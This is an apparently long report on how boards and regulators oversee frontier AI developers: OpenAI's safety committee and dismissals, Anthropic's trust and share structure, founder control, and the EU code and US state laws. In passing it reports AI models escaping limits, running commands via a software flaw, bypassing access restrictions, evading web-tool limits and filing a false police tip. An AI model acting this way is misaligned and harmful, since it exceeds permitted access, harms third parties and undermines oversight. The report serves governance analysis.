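Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined the models' behaviour. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident.

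The employees give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says she was told it was because she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked for it to be removed once she no longer needed it. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

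Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This fear could harm the committee even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them, because employees who do not know what could get them dismissed may keep quiet. Boeing's reporting channels had a similar weakness when staff feared retaliation.

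The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of its four embedded assessors. The committee is well placed to investigate the rest of the dispute because it can ask for evidence that OpenAI will not publish.

### Part-time directors and overlapping boards

Not For Private Gain argues that the committee lacks the means to use its powers. Its members work part-time, and the lawyers found no public evidence that it has its own staff. By September 2026 the nonprofit had hired people to give away money but had no chief executive. One of the lawyers, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, had told O'Brien a year earlier that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

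Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He answered that the company does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". A second laboratory at the nonprofit would be wasteful, and the agreements require the company to supply the nonprofit with the people and resources it reasonably needs.

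But the committee needs staff to check the company's work rather than repeat it, and employees who report to OpenAI's executives are poorly placed to do that. Two or three people who answered to Kolter could read incident reports, talk to researchers and notice when a briefing left out a serious event. The critics are probably right about this, unless the committee has staff that OpenAI has not disclosed.

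The overlap between the boards is harder to judge. When Not For Private Gain wrote its report, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are OpenAI customers. Directors on both boards hear what the company's board hears, so executives would find it harder to keep the nonprofit uninformed. But the nonprofit is supposed to overrule the company when necessary, and these directors might have to overrule a decision they had just helped to make.

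OpenAI has some safeguards against this. The mission-only rule applies to directors on the company's board, and those who sit on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties. Altman is the only director who works for the company. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, and the agreements required a second such director by late October 2026.

Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former head of alignment research, appears to fill that place. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its own board and to the committee, but made him only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

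In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there is now a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He added that by joining the board he was neither endorsing nor criticising the company's practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

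Kolter and Christiano give the committee expertise that BP's committee lacked. Both know enough about AI to ask why a test is missing or a result looks too good. However, Christiano is another part-time member. He also works at the US government centre that evaluates AI models, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. If the committee's other three members have not changed since late 2025, members who sit only on the nonprofit's board are still outnumbered three to two.

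### The annual report on the mission

The agreements also require OpenAI Group PBC to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. It had not published one as of September 2026, but Not For Private Gain expected the first soon because the restructuring would be a year old in late October. The lawyers asked OpenAI to explain in that report when the committee had delayed models, what staff and money the committee had, and how it learned of the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

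OpenAI could easily answer these questions without revealing technical secrets. For example, it could say when the committee first heard about the agents' behaviour, or how many people work for the committee. But the commitment is to report on progress towards the mission, and OpenAI could probably meet it without mentioning the committee's work.

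## Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX: who chooses the directors

OpenAI's directors answer to a nonprofit. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the founders hold enough votes to choose the directors. These arrangements affect safety because a director who wants to delay a model may have to defy the people who can end that director's term.

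### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* notes that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. Customers and suppliers can negotiate terms with a company, but most people an AI model might harm have no contract with its developer and nothing to bargain with. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic could let its directors consider those people's interests, but the people themselves could not remove a director who ignored them. Anthropic therefore created the Trust as what it called a different kind of stockholder.

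The trust holds special Class T stock, which earns no money but lets it elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that this number grows in stages. It is now four of seven. Anthropic expects the trustees to stay out of ordinary business and concentrate on extreme risks, for example by making sure leaders test future models carefully instead of racing to release them first.

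In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock for the company after the sale.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the directors the trust does not choose | No |
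| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The trust therefore chooses four directors, and the founders can normally choose the other three. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board, will hold two of those three seats.

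Accounts differ on whether the trust can do more than choose directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to block major decisions. Anthropic's own description mentions only a right to receive notice of actions that could significantly change the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example of such an action. If the trustees objected, they would presumably have to rely on the directors they chose to stop it.

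The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Anthropic's filing as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They probably cannot veto a release themselves unless an unpublished agreement gives them more authority.

### The trustees and an empty board seat

In late October, the trust had four members and one vacant seat, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve. The newest member is Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who belongs to a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security.

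Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, of whom only Shah remains. Paul Christiano, who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, was also one of the five. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, although Anthropic says they consult the company. Anthropic announced the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a trustee in January 2026, but he was no longer listed as one by October.

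None of the four current trustees is known mainly for research on AI safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Governance skills may be enough for choosing directors, but the trustees also receive Anthropic's risk reports. Like the members of BP's safety committee, they may struggle to notice when a report leaves out an important test. They could hire technical staff who do not answer to Anthropic, as some commentators have urged.

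In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. The latest was Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's directors lost their majority in May, when one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to loops.

That left six directors. The trust had elected Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former White House official Chris Liddell. Stockholders had elected the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi. If the board splits evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, can break the tie unless he has a conflict of interest, so the directors elected by stockholders would usually have won a dispute between the two groups.

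During those months, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems, amended its charter and prepared to give its founders extra votes. There is no public evidence that the directors split over any of this. The trust may have had good reasons to search slowly, but it could have restored its majority by appointing one person. Filling seats is the trust's main power, so a long vacancy matters more here than on most boards.

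### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct mistakes in its design. In 2023 it said most changes would need the trustees' agreement, but "failsafe" provisions let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power.

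This made some outsiders doubt that the trust had any real power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. When loops read the company's amended charter in October 2026, it contained no way for stockholders to override the trust, and converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. The override is therefore presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not made public.

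Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together will be able to overrule the trust. The employees would presumably take part through their Class E stock. Anthropic's staff might therefore be able to defeat the trustees by a vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get Altman back.

That could protect the company from a trust that acts rashly. It also means the trustees may need support from employee shareholders, who work for the executives the trustees oversee. The founders would still need the employees' help, and employees who care about safety could refuse it. Some commentators have suggested that Dario Amodei should promise not to fight an attempt by the board or trust to remove him, and that staff should not help him fight it. Such a promise would be hard to enforce, but breaking it would at least be embarrassing.

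The founders' extra votes can also end. A founder can lose their place in the company that holds the Class F share if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are guilty of serious misconduct or another "cause". The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining. The board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Because only one group would come up for election each year, a hostile buyer would take longer to gain control of the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic then.

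Anthropic's trust was designed to make the board more independent of commercial interests, but it has also made it easier for an executive to help oversee the board's own governance. Because the trust chooses most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules, including one that requires an independent committee to handle nominations and governance. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

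### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the board and trust usually see a risk report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. If the trustees read a report and conclude that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has accepted too much risk, they can advise him to change course. If he refuses, they can ask the four directors they elected to intervene, and four votes out of seven would be enough to overrule or dismiss him. If one of the four sided with him, the trust could replace that director and try again.

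This power is strong, but slow and drastic for a dispute over a single model. The trustees would have to understand the report, agree among themselves and perhaps find a new director, while the model might already be on sale. They would also have to keep all four seats filled, since three votes would not be a majority of a full board. Meanwhile, the founders could try to rally employees against the trust.

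A board committee could act sooner. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in late October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan's experience in the drug industry is relevant because drug companies must show regulators that a product is safe enough before selling it. But neither member is an AI researcher, and the scaling policy does not let the committee decide whether to proceed. OpenAI's safety committee has clearer power because it can halt a release.

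### What the board heard about Claude's unintended actions

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form. It also bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies.

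Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier. It briefed the White House and notified the agencies. In one July case, Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly when its board or the trust learned of these actions. Its directors may well have known before the White House did. But if staff took two months to detect and report the false tip, the directors probably could not have learned of it promptly, however well executives kept the board informed.

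Anthropic also said little about the board's role after the more serious incidents. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the company's response at length but mentioned neither the board nor the trust.

That account includes the kind of information directors need. Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence in these tests, much as Boeing's software relied on a single sensor. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use too long. Anthropic had expanded its monitoring and security work before the summer, but it admitted that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

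It also says that in April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month so that staff could repair them. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. After the July incidents, it paused some of its tests and higher-risk training. These decisions suggest that management was willing to give up some speed for safety. They also involve strategy, spending and risk, which are a board's responsibility, but outsiders can't tell whether the directors approved them, questioned them or only heard about them afterwards.

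After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disclosed that it was briefing its safety committee. Anthropic could publish a similar disclosure without revealing technical secrets. Anthropic could also require staff to tell the safety and risk committee about any incident serious enough to report to the White House. The board already gets notices about breaches of the scaling policy, but these would not be enough, because a model can do something alarming without any employee breaking the policy.

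### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta have no equivalent of the trust. Both gave their founders shares with extra votes. As of 2025, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% at Meta. SpaceX took over the AI developer xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's recent public offering concentrated power with its chief executive, Elon Musk, according to a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

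A shareholder with more than half of the votes can normally decide who sits on the board. Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes and is also its chairman and chief executive, so the directors who supervise him depend on him for their seats. OpenAI's old board could at least dismiss Altman, though it could not make the dismissal last. If Meta's directors dismissed Zuckerberg, he could use his votes to replace them.

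Alphabet and Meta have traditionally assigned much of their risk oversight to board audit committees, which also oversee the accounts. In 2024, Alphabet's shareholders rejected a proposal to add AI oversight to the charter of its audit and compliance committee. Companies often respond to such proposals by saying the board already oversees the subject. That may be true, but Boeing's audit committee was also responsible for risk and dealt mainly with financial risk. Naming AI safety in a charter makes it harder for directors to neglect it.

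Meta's history shows why ignoring shareholders can be risky, though the issue was children's safety rather than catastrophic risk. For years the company resisted activist shareholders who raised the issue at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to Ya Libnan. Nobody can show that adopting the activists' proposals would have prevented the harm or the settlement. But the risk they warned about was real, and because of Zuckerberg's votes, Meta could ignore them as long as he agreed with management.

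### How to read a vote that a founder controls

Shareholder proposals at such companies always fail if the founder opposes them, and the published result can make support look weaker than it was. Suppose the founder casts a share *c* of all the votes, and votes against. Everyone else casts the remaining 1 − *c*. If total support is *s*, it must all have come from these other shareholders, so the level of support among them is:

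*s* / (1 − *c*)

For example, if a founder casts 61% of the votes against a proposal and it wins 20% of all votes, it has won a narrow majority of the other shareholders' votes (0.20 / 0.39, or about 51%).

The formula requires the founder's share of the votes cast, which is usually larger than the founder's share of all votes because many small shareholders don't vote. If a founder holds 61% of all votes and uses them all, but other shareholders cast only 80% of theirs, the founder's share of the votes cast is about 66%. The same 20% result then means about 59% support among the others. Some of these others may be executives or allies of the founder, so support among independent investors could be higher.

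At Anthropic, the Class F share will always carry 50.1% of the general vote. If the founders oppose a proposal and it wins 25% of the total vote, it fails even though about half of the Class A votes supported it. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

A strong vote among the other shareholders can still embarrass a board or warn it of a problem. But it is a poor measure of what the public wants, because the people an AI model might harm cannot vote unless they own shares. Even without a controlling founder, most shareholders might prefer a faster release.

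### The case for founder control

Defenders of founder control argue that it lets leaders accept short-term losses for a longer-term goal. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes would help protect Anthropic's leaders from pressure by outside shareholders. Mowshowitz puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. A delay that cost 5% of that would come to $840 million, and many investors would want an explanation.

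Anthropic points to its past decisions to limit access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. These were real sacrifices, but Anthropic made them before its founders had any extra votes, so they do not show that the founders need extra votes. The counterargument is that Anthropic could choose its investors while it was private, and that selling shares to the public will expose it to more pressure.

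Lichtenberg also cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Since 1980, newly listed technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This is decent evidence that founder control doesn't have to hurt investors, though the gap may arise because founders of the most promising companies are better able to demand extra votes. The returns don't show whether founder control makes a company safer, because a company can make its shareholders rich while exposing everyone else to risk.

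The main problem with founder control is that it gives a founder's judgement more weight whether it is good or bad. A founder can ignore impatient investors in order to slow down, or worried ones in order to speed up. Founder control also doesn't relieve pressure from competitors. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless AI can take over the work of improving AI. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in the filing.

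Founder control also separates voting power from ownership. Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 240 million shares. The company has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the total, into a charitable fund, which implies that the founders together own roughly 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but 50.1% of the general vote. That gives them less reason to chase profit, but they would also bear less of the financial cost of a bad decision.

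Unlike control by a single founder, Anthropic's arrangement protects the company from one founder's bad judgement, because at least four of the seven founders normally have to agree on how to vote their special share. However, the seven have worked together for years, and two are siblings. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. A serious disagreement among the founders could therefore give the decision to the same investors whose influence the arrangement was meant to limit.

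### The case for the trust

Unlike founders, the trust's members do not own shares or run the company, so they can judge a release without losing money or admitting that their own strategy was wrong. They can also replace directors who have become too close to management, which no outside body could do at OpenAI in 2023. The trust has no expiry date, so it could still restrain Anthropic if the founders left and their successors cared less about safety.

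The trustees are independent of shareholders but not accountable to the public, because they choose one another and voters cannot remove them. OpenAI's safety commitments are easier for outsiders to defend, because two state attorneys general secured them and can object if the company breaks them. Anthropic designed its own trust, and nobody outside the company can fully judge the trust's strength while the trust agreement is unpublished.

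Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. So far there is no public example of the trust opposing the founders on either. That may mean the founders have been careful, that disagreements stayed private, or that the trustees have not pushed very hard. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the share sale to put increasing pressure on Anthropic's governance. If a safe decision costs public investors billions of dollars after the sale, the founders and trustees might well agree on what to do. The trust would matter most if they disagreed, and its success would depend on whether its four directors stayed united and whether Anthropic's employees supported them.

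## The EU Code of Practice and US state laws: what developers' boards must do

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust came from company decisions and, in OpenAI's case, an agreement with two attorneys general. The European Union, California and New York have written rules for large frontier developers generally. Most of these rules bind the company but give its directors no specific task. The main exceptions are a voluntary European code, which describes a role for the board in some detail, and a California provision that requires developers to share certain staff warnings with directors.

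### Commitment 8 of the EU code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose harms could spread widely. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, but does not mention boards.

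A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on the most capable models. The experts who led the drafting assumed this part would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Commitment 8 of this chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk inside the company into four parts and suggests who should hold each one.

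| Responsibility | What it involves | Who the Code suggests should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development, and the managers under them |
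| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners, checking their work and assessing risks | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the company's processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or someone similar, with internal auditors and outside help where appropriate |

Ownership, support and assurance closely match the three lines model, with the board's oversight above them. The Code presumes that a company following this arrangement has allocated responsibility properly, but a company may choose another that suits its structure. Smaller companies can give oversight to a single director.

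The Code refers to the "management body" rather than the board because company law differs between countries. In some countries, companies have one board, while in others the people who run the company are separate from those who supervise them. At an American developer, the directors would normally do the supervising. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could probably qualify as a suitable independent body, although it belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company.

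### What must reach the directors

Under Commitment 8, directors or the independent body must receive assurance about whether the company's risk processes are adequate. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that the Code lets companies decide how to organise and staff this work. A company could, for instance, hire its own auditors or pay an outside firm.

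A board can receive assurance about processes without getting news about a particular model. Suppose again that tests show a new model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer must describe the risk and its safeguards in a Model Report, and must normally give the report to the AI Office, the EU body that enforces these rules, by the time it releases the model. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Commitment 8 does not require anyone to send the report to the directors, so AI Office officials could know more about a release than the board responsible for it.

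The Code likewise sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, but none for telling the board. A company has two days to tell the Office after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

These deadlines also do little to reward fast detection, because they run from when the company learns of its model's involvement. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July 2026, about nine days after the break-in began. If the Code covered the incident, an initial report was due by 25 July.

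Directors do not have to approve the company's safety framework either. A company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but a framework counts as confirmed once it has the approvals required by the company's own procedures. If those procedures don't require the board's approval, the company can confirm the framework without it.

Commitment 8 is more demanding about resources. Management bodies must oversee whether everyone with one of the four responsibilities, including the members of the oversight committee, has appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Critics who want OpenAI's committee to have its own staff could therefore cite the Code as well as OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general. "Appropriate" is very open to argument, but a company with risks this large would find it hard to defend a part-time committee with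 no staff and only management's briefings.

The Code also requires companies to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples of signs of one include staff who can challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff are comfortable raising concerns. A board could ask for the survey results every year. Such results might have warned Boeing's directors that employees feared retaliation. Another sign is that the company does not punish people for giving the authorities information about systemic risks. This wording would not clearly cover the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees, because one of them says the issue was how he had communicated with METR, an evaluator, not a public authority.

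### What signing the Code does

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

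Meta must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it does. For companies that signed, the European Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, which gives them less paperwork and more certainty. Bertuzzi also reported that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A senior executive can sign for the company, so a developer can take on Commitment 8 without a board vote.

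The Code therefore has more force than an ordinary voluntary pledge but less than a statute. A signatory that ignored Commitment 8 would lose its simplest way of proving that it complies with the Act, but it might still argue that it manages risk well enough without a board committee, since the Act does not require one.

### Enforcement in Europe so far

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

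The AI Office may struggle to use all these powers at once. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems.

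The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The outcome is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research, and the models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers such cases. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission accepts that argument, it could also ask what the companies' directors knew, although nobody has reported that it plans to.

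### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law requires these developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025).

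The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, reviews safeguards before deciding to release a model, uses outside evaluators and manages risks from models it uses internally. Another subject is the "internal governance practices" meant to ensure that all this happens. That phrase could cover a board committee, quarterly reports to directors or a memo to the chief executive, so a developer that gave its board no role could still meet the requirement.

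SB 53 also requires developers to review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't require directors to approve or read any of these documents.

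Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. Most of it covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). The Hugging Face break-in caused none of these.

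The break-in might still count under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. But the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, not their honesty, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the incident qualified.

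### Staff warnings that must go to directors

SB 53 guarantees directors information only through its whistleblower provisions. A large developer must give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to warn the company. Employees can use it to report violations of the law and activities that pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

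Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code requires the company to share these warnings, and its responses, with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a warning accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. The company must also give the employee who raised the warning monthly updates on its investigation.

SB 53 partly fixes a weakness in Anthropic's internal channel, which is only for breaches of its scaling policy. Under SB 53, a researcher could report a danger when nobody had broken that policy, and the directors would have to receive the warning even if management disagreed. The directors would also find it harder to deny that they knew about the risk if they were later sued over their oversight duty.

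But a company can comply with the quarterly rule and still warn directors too late. At OpenAI, only about six weeks passed between late May, when a team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, and the start of the Hugging Face break-in. The rule also covers only warnings that staff make through the official process. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly emailed top executives about poor monitoring may not have used that process, in which case the rule did not require the company to show directors the emails.

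SB 53 also bans developers from retaliating against these employees for taking such concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate or fix the problem. A director might count as someone with authority over the employee, but the list does not appear to include external evaluators such as METR.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company with $50 billion in yearly sales takes in that much in about ten minutes, and its maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion. Several violations could cost more, and a public finding might do more damage than the fine, but the penalty alone is unlikely to change a board's mind about a valuable release.

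### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but thought it too vague, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final version uses California's definition of covered models and keeps several of the original provisions.

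New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, file disclosures with the state and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk (2026). The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), an automated news article, gives the deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours, which would be shorter than California's usual 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

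All of these duties fall on the company, and executives could carry them out without involving the board. A 72-hour deadline for reporting to the state might help indirectly, because the company would need a quick way to get bad news to senior people. A board could require that any report to the state go to its safety committee at the same time.

New York may yet add more detail. The law lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The department also regulates banks, and its cybersecurity rules already require banks' security chiefs to report to the board at least once a year. It could conceivably write a similar rule for AI developers.

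### How the published frameworks score

California and New York require developers to follow safety frameworks that the developers write themselves, so these laws are only as strict as the commitments in those frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. The researchers, from SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, a supporting quotation and a suggested improvement for each company on each criterion.

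Anthropic came top with 34% and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score achieved by any company on each criterion would score 54%, which is called the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risk | 20% | 75% |

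The governance criteria cover board oversight, audit, how companies make decisions, who can challenge them, risk culture and transparency. The gap between the median and the ceiling is largest for these criteria, which suggests that companies could improve their governance without waiting for new science. They could copy one another, or banks and airlines.

The weakest results concern the people who would give a board independent information. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75%, presumably because of its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, even though Commitment 8 treats it, or an equivalent, as part of good practice.

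Every company also scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A board that approves such a framework has not really decided how much risk the company may take, because executives can settle what the words mean when a release is due.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores involve judgement and that a framework may not reflect what a company does. For example, a score for OpenAI based on the Preparedness Framework would be too low, because that document omits the safety committee's power to stop a release. A score could also be too high, because a company can describe an excellent committee that never receives bad news.

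Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic has since replaced the policy behind its top score and dropped its unconditional promise on risk. The study had warned that judging risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the industry. OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework and has published a separate framework for regulators.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

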